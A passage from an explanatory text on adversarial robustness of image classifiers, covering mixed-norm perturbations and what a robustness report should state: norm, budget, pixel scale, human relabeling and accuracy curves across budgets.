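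*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found masked gradients with both strategies on MNIST, and its results depended strongly on the training settings. It reports that most earlier methods for several norms protected digit classifiers against only two of the three norms. The paper plots a separate curve for each norm, which shows gaps that a single average would hide.

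Robustness in each norm separately doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations that mix them. An attacker can use half of the l-infinity budget on a faint pattern and half of the l1 budget on a few strong changes, and the sum may lie outside both allowed regions. Tramèr and Boneh found that such mixtures lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Even if both thresholds are correct, a mixed perturbation may change the image's true class, so human readers need to check these extra failures separately.

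### What a report of robustness must state

A robust accuracy means little without the norm, the budget, the number of values in each image and the pixel scale. Galloway and colleagues, for example, write budgets as fractions of the pixel range for digits and as whole steps out of 255 for photographs. They state which scale they are using, so readers can compare the figures. If a network standardises its input, the report should give the budget as measured before that step.

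The report should then explain why images keep their true class within the budget. Citing common practice leaves that explanation to an earlier paper, whose threshold may be as arbitrary as the factor in κ/10 that decided Fawzi and colleagues' conclusions. Labels from people who saw perturbed images are better evidence, especially if someone searched for changes that would mislead them. If people relabel some images within the budget, the report should give the share of relabeled images beside the robust accuracy.

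Readers also need a curve that starts at a budget of zero, with the threshold marked on it. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results at only one budget, so readers couldn't tell whether the ranking would change at a slightly different budget. A full curve takes much more computation, because it requires a search for the minimal perturbation of every image. If that is too much computation, results at several budgets on both sides of the threshold would at least reveal a sudden drop like the one between 0.30 and 0.34.

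Finally, the report should include a second norm that allows a different shape of perturbation, with its own justified threshold and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. For a classifier trained against l-infinity perturbations, l2 is a good choice because it allows larger changes to fewer values. For the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, the report would then list 88% accuracy at 0.3 in l-infinity and 35% at 1.5 in l2.
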